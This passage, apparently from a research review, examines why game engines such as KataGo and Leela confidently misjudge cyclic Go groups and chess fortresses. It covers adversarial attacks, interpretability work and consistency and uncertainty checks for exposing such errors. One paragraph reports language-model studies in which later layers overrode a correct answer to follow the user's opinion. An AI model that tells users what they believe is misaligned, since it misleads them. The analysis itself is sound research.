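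A simpler interpretation is also possible. KataGo rates the two positions in a pair very differently, so any channel that encodes its judgment of who is winning must differ too. Such a channel could well activate across the whole board and change sign with the player to move, as these two do. If so, M4 and K15 show only that the network has already reached the wrong conclusion.

An intervention like Du's could separate the two readings. Researchers would copy M4 and K15 from the broken ring into the closed one and check whether the evaluation recovers. Recovery would show that the channels are on the path from the ring to the wrong evaluation. To find where the path begins, researchers would have to repeat the copying at earlier layers. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a possible place for targeted interventions.

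### Missing positions and missing opponents

One explanation is that the training data contained too few of these positions. Large, vulnerable rings arose in well under one game in a thousand, and KataGo improved once its developers added them. Larger networks did not learn the defence noticeably faster. KataGo networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks resisted the original adversary at about the same rate after training on the same amount of data.

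Wu also spent hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group has different numbers of liberties, or different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. Memorising that a certain shape is dangerous doesn't help here, because the answer depends on the count.

The added games seem to have moved the weak points instead of removing them. After Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired network, the adversary's win rate against the *original* KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. This drop suggests that large rings don't all fool every network equally, though it may also reflect differences in the moves the two networks play before a ring forms.

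A shortage of data explains why an error survives training, but not why it takes a particular form. KataGo and the three other engines that Wu tested all rate doomed rings as safe. Without any relevant training, one might expect more arbitrary evaluations, like AlphaZero's on the Penrose chess positions, where the raw evaluation favoured the side with only pawns. A shared miscount would explain why the Go engines all make the same mistake.

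Self-play could make the shortage worse. If a ring arises and both sides rate it as safe, the attacker does not attack, the owner usually wins, and the result enters the training data as more evidence that rings are safe. In games that start with the ring already under attack, the search is much more likely to find the capture by chance, which may be why seeding worked.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, whereas practical self-play can leave weaknesses in place by cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that this cycling decreases in games like Go as players get stronger. The adversary that beats KataGo and loses to novices is a counterexample at a very high level of play.

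Self-play can also produce a wrong evaluation even with plenty of data. Wang and colleagues composed a position in which Black moves first and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two separate groups. Once all the groups are joined, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time because a single mistake loses the game. A value head that predicted these games perfectly would give Black a 60% chance of winning a position that correct play always wins, and training on more games of the same quality would not correct this error.

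The ring error can occur without self-play. The convolutional network of Ju and colleagues made it after training only on human games. Vulnerable rings are also rare in human games, so rarity and a convolutional network seem to be enough to cause the error.

Any fault that comes from self-play would also affect engines for other games and other systems that generate their own training examples. Wang and colleagues list some alternatives but do not test them on rings. One is counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts play according to how much better other actions would have done. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players. Related methods have scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and other researchers train populations of different players.

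### Solutions that Leela's last layers override

A network can also compute the right answer and still output the wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues found this in Leela's 15-layer chess network. They got a choice of move at each layer by turning off all later layers and passing the result to the policy head. On puzzles with one clearly winning move, that move often ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

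Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. From about 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, they selected difficult ones with a forced line. The network solved 23,601 of these and forgot 8,648. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and almost half end in checkmate. In 68% of them, the network's final choice was a quiet move.

The network seems to find the intermediate solution by looking ahead rather than by a lucky guess. A connection in one of its attention heads carries information from the square where the winning line's third move lands to the square where its first move lands. Sandmann and colleagues cut this connection in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where the network seemed to be looking ahead and the right move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead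 cut the other 4,095 connections in the same head.

They attribute the override to learned priors, general preferences that are sensible in most training positions. They measured these priors with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old Stockfish version, such as king safety and threats, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the team adjusted the layer 13 activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more and lost 129.

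That is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the error. But the push also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved at any layer, so it did more than undo an override. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help on them anyway. The causal tests also cover only one network, although other Leela networks forget puzzles too.

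Leela would have learned to solve the forgotten puzzles if such positions had occurred in training, but they most likely never did, so the training objective was not at fault. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the puzzles to see what the policy head would have learned from them. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move.

The value head gives the forgotten puzzles a low win probability (21.6% on average, against 63.0% on solved ones) because of the policy head's errors. It predicts the results of self-play, so its estimate should match the average outcome of the moves the policy head would play. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by averaging the value head's win probabilities after each legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability of playing that move. The result was 23.0%, close to the value head's own 21.6%. The policy head gives the winning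 move an average probability of only 16.9%, but that move contributes more than half of the 23.0%.

So 21.6% is a reasonable forecast for a player who usually misses the win. After the winning move is played, the average rises to 75.6%. These averages are too far from 0 to count as confident misevaluations, but they show how a policy head's blind spot can carry over to the value head even when the network represents the solution internally. Examining KataGo layer by layer could show whether a correct evaluation of a doomed ring appears at any layer before a later one overrides it.

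Newer work breaks activations down into smaller parts. *Chessformer* (2026) trains an additional model that rewrites a chess network's activations as 8,192 features, each active on few positions, and interprets each feature through the positions that activate it most strongly. Because the network handles the board square by square, the researchers can also see which square triggers a feature. They find many recognisable chess concepts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) similarly decomposes the computations of a Leela network. These methods may struggle with fortresses, because a network that never learned a concept has no feature for it. Running them on the same blockade with and without a gap would at least show whether the network distinguishes the two.

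### What carries over to other evaluators

Of the four explanations, missing data applies most widely because it does not depend on anything specific to Go, convolution or self-play. Sandmann and colleagues argue that any model trained to do well on average learns preferences that are right on average, and that these can override a correct computation in an unusual case. They cite two studies of language models in which later layers replaced a correct answer found in the middle layers. In one, the prompt contained false examples, and in the other, the final answer followed the user's opinion. The similarity suggests a common cause, but the studies do not establish one.

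Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it is superhuman by a wide margin and trains on games against an opponent that is trying to win. They argue that if even KataGo has such weaknesses, many other systems probably do too. But they concede that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and that only tests in other games and settings can show whether they are.

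Unlike most settings where networks are used, Go has exact rules, so researchers can prove that an evaluation is wrong and generate as many corrected examples as their resources allow. No exact rules determine the right grade for an essay or the right decision on a loan application. A network's errors on those tasks would be harder to demonstrate and repair, and some apparent errors would be disagreements about the standard.

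Go engines also train on the result of the game, which is what matters. Other evaluators often train on a substitute, such as people's ratings of earlier outputs, so they can go wrong even on familiar inputs if the substitute rewards the wrong thing. The Go and chess findings don't show how often that happens.

The dedicated attacker is probably the most important difference between game engines and other evaluators. Few evaluators face an opponent that can train for a million games against a frozen copy of them. When nobody gains from an error, the adversary's win rate is a poor guide to the risk.

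But errors can also appear without an attacker, when a system searches for the option its evaluator scores highest. In one chess ending, Leela's search for a long time preferred a drawn position to two won ones because the value head scored it higher. Rybka took Hazai's queen because it overrated the blocked position that followed. Any system that picks among many options by a learned score can make the same kind of mistake, because the highest-scoring options include a disproportionate share of overrated ones.

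Look-ahead can correct some of these errors, and with enough search Leela solves most of its forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues expect the override to be more visible in models that people use without search. They extend the argument to language models that learn to reason by sampling many solutions and reinforcing the successful ones. If a model's preferences keep it from ever sampling the right solution, training cannot reinforce it. Leela's search can overcome a low prior because it evaluates the positions that follow a move and passes the values back, but sampling whole solutions provides no such feedback along the way. Sandmann and colleagues have not tested this argument on a language model.

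## Signs that could reveal a wrong evaluation when the answer is unknown

People who consult an engine rarely have a tablebase or a trained adversary to check it against. They can still check whether the engine's evaluation changes when it shouldn't, how much error the engine predicts in that evaluation, and whether other evaluations, such as a second engine's, agree. Researchers have tried several of these checks on ordinary positions, but very few on rings or fortresses.

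### Positions that must have equal values

Nobody can say for certain how good a complicated chess position is, but any club player can name pairs of positions that must be equally good. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned such pairs into a test. If some inputs stand in a relation $P$, the true answers must stand in a relation $Q$, and an evaluator $f$ is consistent when its outputs do too:

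$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots).$$

A single violation proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong, though not which one. They applied four rules to Leela:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.
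- **Mirroring.** Swapping the colours and flipping the board gives the other player the same position.
- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

Tests of the first three rules used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Tests of the last rule used 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, one piece more than tablebases cover. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which it gave on a scale from −1 to +1.

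| Rule | Differ by more than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | below 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0% |

Large violations are rare but easy to recognise. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended the rook move Re8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, the chance was 0%, because Re8 gave White an opportunity to checkmate.

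Most of the violations are too small to reveal a confident error. If two positions have the same true value and their evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more, which is a modest mistake. The check can expose an evaluation of 0.98 for a lost position only if the other position gets a very different evaluation, and differences above 1.0 occurred in fewer than one case in 10,000.

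More search reduces the violations slowly. With no search, 11.2% of Leela's recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. The share fell to 0.2% with 400 positions searched and 0.03% with 3,200.

A targeted search finds large differences in evaluation more often than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that kept the boards where a 180-degree rotation changed Leela's evaluation most, swapped pieces between them and altered them at random. When Leela searched 1,600 positions per board, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of random boards and in 0.08% to 0.2% of the boards from three runs of the algorithm. Stockfish 15.1 also broke all four consistency rules, though most of its evaluations differed by no more than 0.25. The two engines' differences are not directly comparable, even on the same scale.

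A consistent evaluator can still be wrong about every fortress. A program that only counts material, for example, gives mirrored and rotated boards the same score, and moving a piece without capturing leaves its count unchanged. In Hazai's drawn fortress, it would put White far ahead before and after every shuffle of the queen.

The rotation check catches some errors better than others. An arbitrary output on an unfamiliar board has a fair chance of changing when the board is rotated, but a mistaken rule, such as overrating material or counting a ring's liberties twice, tends to give the same wrong answer both times. Rotation might still expose a mistaken rule in Go, since Du found that Leela Zero handles ladders in different directions by separate mechanisms. Nobody seems to have published results of this check on cyclic groups or Penrose positions. Fluri and colleagues drew their test positions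 from master games and random boards, not from known failures, and they warn that passing such checks does not justify absolute trust.

### Stones that should not matter

A related check is to make a small change to the position that shouldn't affect the result. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added either one stone or one stone of each colour to positions from real Go games, at points where they make no difference. In one position, KataGo with 50 visits would have killed a large white group, but after two such stones were added, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the group live.

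Lan and colleagues used KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits, which they call the examiner, to decide which stones make no difference. A stone counts as meaningless if the examiner's win rate after playing it is within 0.1 of the win rate after passing. The stone must also lie inside one player's territory, where people can usually see that it achieves nothing. An attack on the evaluation succeeds if the tested engine's win rate is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original position but far from it on the altered one. The table gives the results for KataGo on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, where "far" means a gap of at least 0.5.

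| Visits by the tested engine | Games with a wrong evaluation | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These are shares of games rather than positions, and a game counted if the engine failed on any one of its altered positions, which averaged about 600,000 per game. The figures therefore show that a search can easily find such failures, not that they are common. Fifty visits is also a small search, since Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs about 128 to surpass the best humans.

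Some of the errors were confident. On a larger collection of games, Lan and colleagues raised the required gap to 0.9, so one win rate had to be above 90% and the other below 10%. KataGo's network without search still failed in 62% of the games. Because the examiner's evaluation is not a proof, they also showed three amateurs 100 random examples from their experiments. The amateurs agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all 100, quickly in 90 cases and after more thought in the other ten. They recognised every losing move by a network without search, but only 70% of those by engines that searched.

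Wang and colleagues object that the resulting move history is unrealistic. Go networks take recent moves as input along with the board, and the attack records the added stones as the latest moves. No strong player would have just played them, so the network receives a history unlike those in its training games, even if the board looks normal.

Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. They found that the networks rely too heavily on the last move. In the example above, KataGo's raw network chose the right move again when its input listed a different last move for White. They then averaged the policy head's output over two orderings of the recent moves. Against the network without search, this reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% of games to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. So the history explains some of the failures, but most two-stone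 attacks still worked. The objection matters less to a user who sets up positions by hand, because those have no natural history either. But an opponent would have to reach such a position in a game, and Lan and colleagues had no method for doing that.

For rings, the larger problem is that the examiner may also misjudge them. Suppose an added stone completes a ring around other stones and KataGo's evaluation jumps to 99%. If the examiner makes the same mistake, its evaluation jumps too, so Lan and colleagues' rule classes the stone as meaningful and discards the pair. If both positions already contain the ring, both evaluations are wrong in the same way and no discrepancy appears. This kind of automatic search can find only errors that its examiner does not share.

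Small changes to a position have exposed wrong evaluations of rings. When Wang and colleagues recoloured or moved a stone or two so that a ring no longer closed, KataGo's evaluation changed sharply although the groups' safety had not. The network made the opposite error on Yu's certified Pokémon pairs, where a difference in one fact changed the result but hardly changed the network's value. However, Wang and colleagues already knew that the closed loop was the problem. A user who didn't know this would have to try many small changes and judge whether each one should have changed the result.

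### KataGo's estimate of its own error

KataGo's network has extra outputs that predict how wrong its evaluation is. According to KataGo's release notes, *Releases*, the analysis program reports two of them, rawStWrError for the win rate and rawStScoreError for the score. "St" stands for short-term, and the documentation of a third-party library, docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, describes rawStWrError as a "short-term winrate uncertainty prediction".

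During self-play, KataGo's network learns to predict how far its own evaluation of a position will be from the evaluations that search gives for the next few positions. The gap is usually small in a quiet position and larger in the middle of a fight, where one move can decide the game.

The search gives positions with small predicted errors more weight in its averages than positions with large ones. This makes sense in ordinary play, but its effect on a blind spot depends on which positions get the small predicted errors.

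In the earlier example of a doomed ring, the value head gave nine positions 99% and the tenth, after the capture, 1%, for an average of 89% with equal weights. If large predicted errors cut the weight of each of the nine to a quarter of the tenth's, the average would be 69%, closer to the truth. If small predicted errors gave each of the nine four times the weight of the tenth, the average would be 96%.

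The predicted error is likely to be small on a ring that the network has never learned to judge. Such rings were very rare in the training games before the developers added them, so the output there carries over from ordinary large groups, which are usually safe. The training target for the predicted error also comes from KataGo's own search. If the search misses the capture, the later evaluations stay at 99%, and the recorded error is close to zero. Kong and colleagues describe the same circularity in AlphaZero training generally, where the network fits targets that its own evolving approximation generates.

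The short horizon is another limit, because even a perfectly accurate prediction of short-term error can miss a wrong evaluation that lasts for many moves. In the annotated game from the cyclic attack, White needed more than a hundred moves to surround the ring. KataGo's evaluation barely changed for most of that time, so a correct prediction of short-term error would have been small. The same would be true of a chess fortress. In one drawn game, Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, so a correct prediction of the change over the next few moves would have been close to zero.

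KataGo networks since December 2022 have trained on games that start with rings of stones. In those games the evaluation sometimes collapses within a few moves, so the network may have learned to predict larger errors in positions with rings. If it has, the predicted error would work best as a warning on the rings that the developers already knew about.

KataGo predicts an owner for every point on a scale from −1 to +1, and it can also report the standard deviation of these predictions across the search. This could be a more visible sign than the win rate. If KataGo assigns the ring to its owner in 99 of 100 searched positions and to the opponent in one, the searched win rate is still 98%, but the standard deviation on the ring's points is 0.2, against nearly zero on settled points. It would also show the user where on the board to look. If no searched position contains the capture, however,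 the standard deviation on the ring is zero too.

No one seems to have published a test of either number on cyclic positions, although it would take little effort. A researcher could compare the two numbers in Pelrine's ten test positions with those in ordinary positions from the same stage of the game.

In *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go*, Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and Jalilvand (2026) give a Go network a "belief" head that estimates uncertainty and the stability of the position, and a gate that filters out overconfident choices by the policy head. They report more wins without search and fewer overconfident errors on ordinary consumer hardware. Those results are for average play, and a belief head trained on games without large rings would have the same gap in its training as the value head.

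### Raw against searched evaluations

Some programs let a user compare the engine's evaluation before and after search. AutoGo, a Go tool for playing against an engine, can display the evaluation after each candidate move either with or without search, and its instructions suggest looking for moves where the two disagree.

A disagreement between an engine's raw evaluation and its search result can signal a wrong evaluation. In both of the drawn Penrose positions that Zahavy and colleagues examined closely, AlphaZero's raw evaluation had White winning. Search changed one evaluation to the correct draw and the other to a loss. The disagreement would have been a useful warning in both cases, and in the second it was the only sign of trouble because both evaluations were wrong. Two positions are too few to show how often this check works.

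A gap between the network's raw evaluation and the searched one would have given little warning in KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary, where the searched win rate usually stayed near certainty until just before the capture. The gap opens when the search finds the capture, and by then the fall in the searched win rate is already a warning. The adversary's forecasts were better, but a user would need to train an adversary first.

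False alarms are also likely. Raw evaluations change a lot in ordinary positions, as the 11.2% figure for Leela without search suggests, and search is meant to correct them. A user who distrusted the search's evaluation whenever the gap was large would distrust many correct ones.

An evaluation can be wrong even when short and long searches agree. Guid and Bratko treat a score that stops changing with depth as a sign of a possible fortress. In one of the Go endgames that Husna and Müller studied, KataGo settled on a losing move and gave it almost all further visits. A changing evaluation can also point to a tactical mistake.

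The policy and value heads can also contradict each other. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares AlphaZero's evaluations with the true value of every legal position in a game small enough to solve. AlphaZero played optimally, but in many positions the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. On AlphaZero's scale of −1 to +1, a noticeable cluster of squared errors lay above 3.5 out of a possible 4, which means it scored won positions below −0.87 or lost ones above +0.87. The errors were larger in positions rarely or never visited in training. A later version of the work, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), reports that a modified AlphaZero reduced the contradictions by more than half.

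Comparing an engine's policy and value heads is the clearest case of a check that flags confident misevaluations in positions whose true values are known. It works only when the two heads fail separately. Sandmann and colleagues also found that on puzzles, Leela's value head usually preferred the position after the move that its policy head had missed. But in the gift attack on KataGo, both heads had the same blind spot, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

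### Other engines and ensembles

Most players already check an engine's evaluation with a second engine. This can expose a fortress, as Leela's evaluation did in the 2025 game where Leela gave up its queen against Stockfish. The two engines use different searches and networks, which probably makes a shared mistake less likely, though Stockfish's training on Leela's evaluations reduces this benefit.

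A second Go engine's agreement with KataGo would have been falsely reassuring on ring-shaped groups, since ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero made the same errors when Wu tested them. In *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes a post in which Wu says he had run such tests a couple of years earlier, before anyone had built an adversary to exploit the error. Wu thinks all AlphaZero-style networks learn some wrong method of judging large groups. The commercial Chinese engines FineArt and Golaxy also misjudged cyclic test positions in the same way as KataGo.

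An ensemble applies the same idea to several networks of one design. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains the usual method. Researchers train a number of networks, often on different versions of the data, and treat the variance of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. With $K$ networks giving values $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and a mean of $\bar v$, that is

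$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k - \bar v)^2 .$$

The networks all fit the training data, so they agree on familiar positions. On an unfamiliar position, the training data doesn't force them to agree, and their outputs may differ. The standard deviation is 0.49 if two of four networks give 99% and the other two give 1%, but it is zero if all four give 99%, whether or not the position is won.

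Wu's comparison was in effect a small ensemble test on a position that KataGo was known to misjudge with confidence. The other networks came from separate projects, so they differed more than the members of an ordinary ensemble would, but they gave the same wrong answer as KataGo. Zahavy and colleagues' team of ten chess players also had largely the same blind spots on the Penrose set. Those players shared one network, though, and separately trained ones might have varied more.

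Comparing an old KataGo network with a recent one would be more informative about rings, because only the recent one has trained on them. This would work for arrangements that appeared in the games added to its training, but both networks could still be wrong about a ring of a new size or with a new group inside, as the May 2024 network was when Tseng and colleagues attacked it.

Recent work on AlphaZero-style engines mostly uses uncertainty to guide training rather than to warn users. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, measures how often the label for a position changes and starts extra self-play games from the most uncertain positions. Joshi's modified search also steers self-play towards positions that the network misjudges. Both methods work only if the error shows up in the engine's own games, which did not happen with rings.

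*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests whether chess networks still choose legal and sensible moves in unusual puzzles and variants. In Chess960 the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, and in Horde White has only pawns. The paper does not test whether the networks can detect that a position is unfamiliar. Testing a detector would require a mixture of ordinary positions and known failures, with a count of how many failures it flags and how many ordinary positions it flags by mistake. No study of game engines seems to have published those two figures for rings or fortresses.
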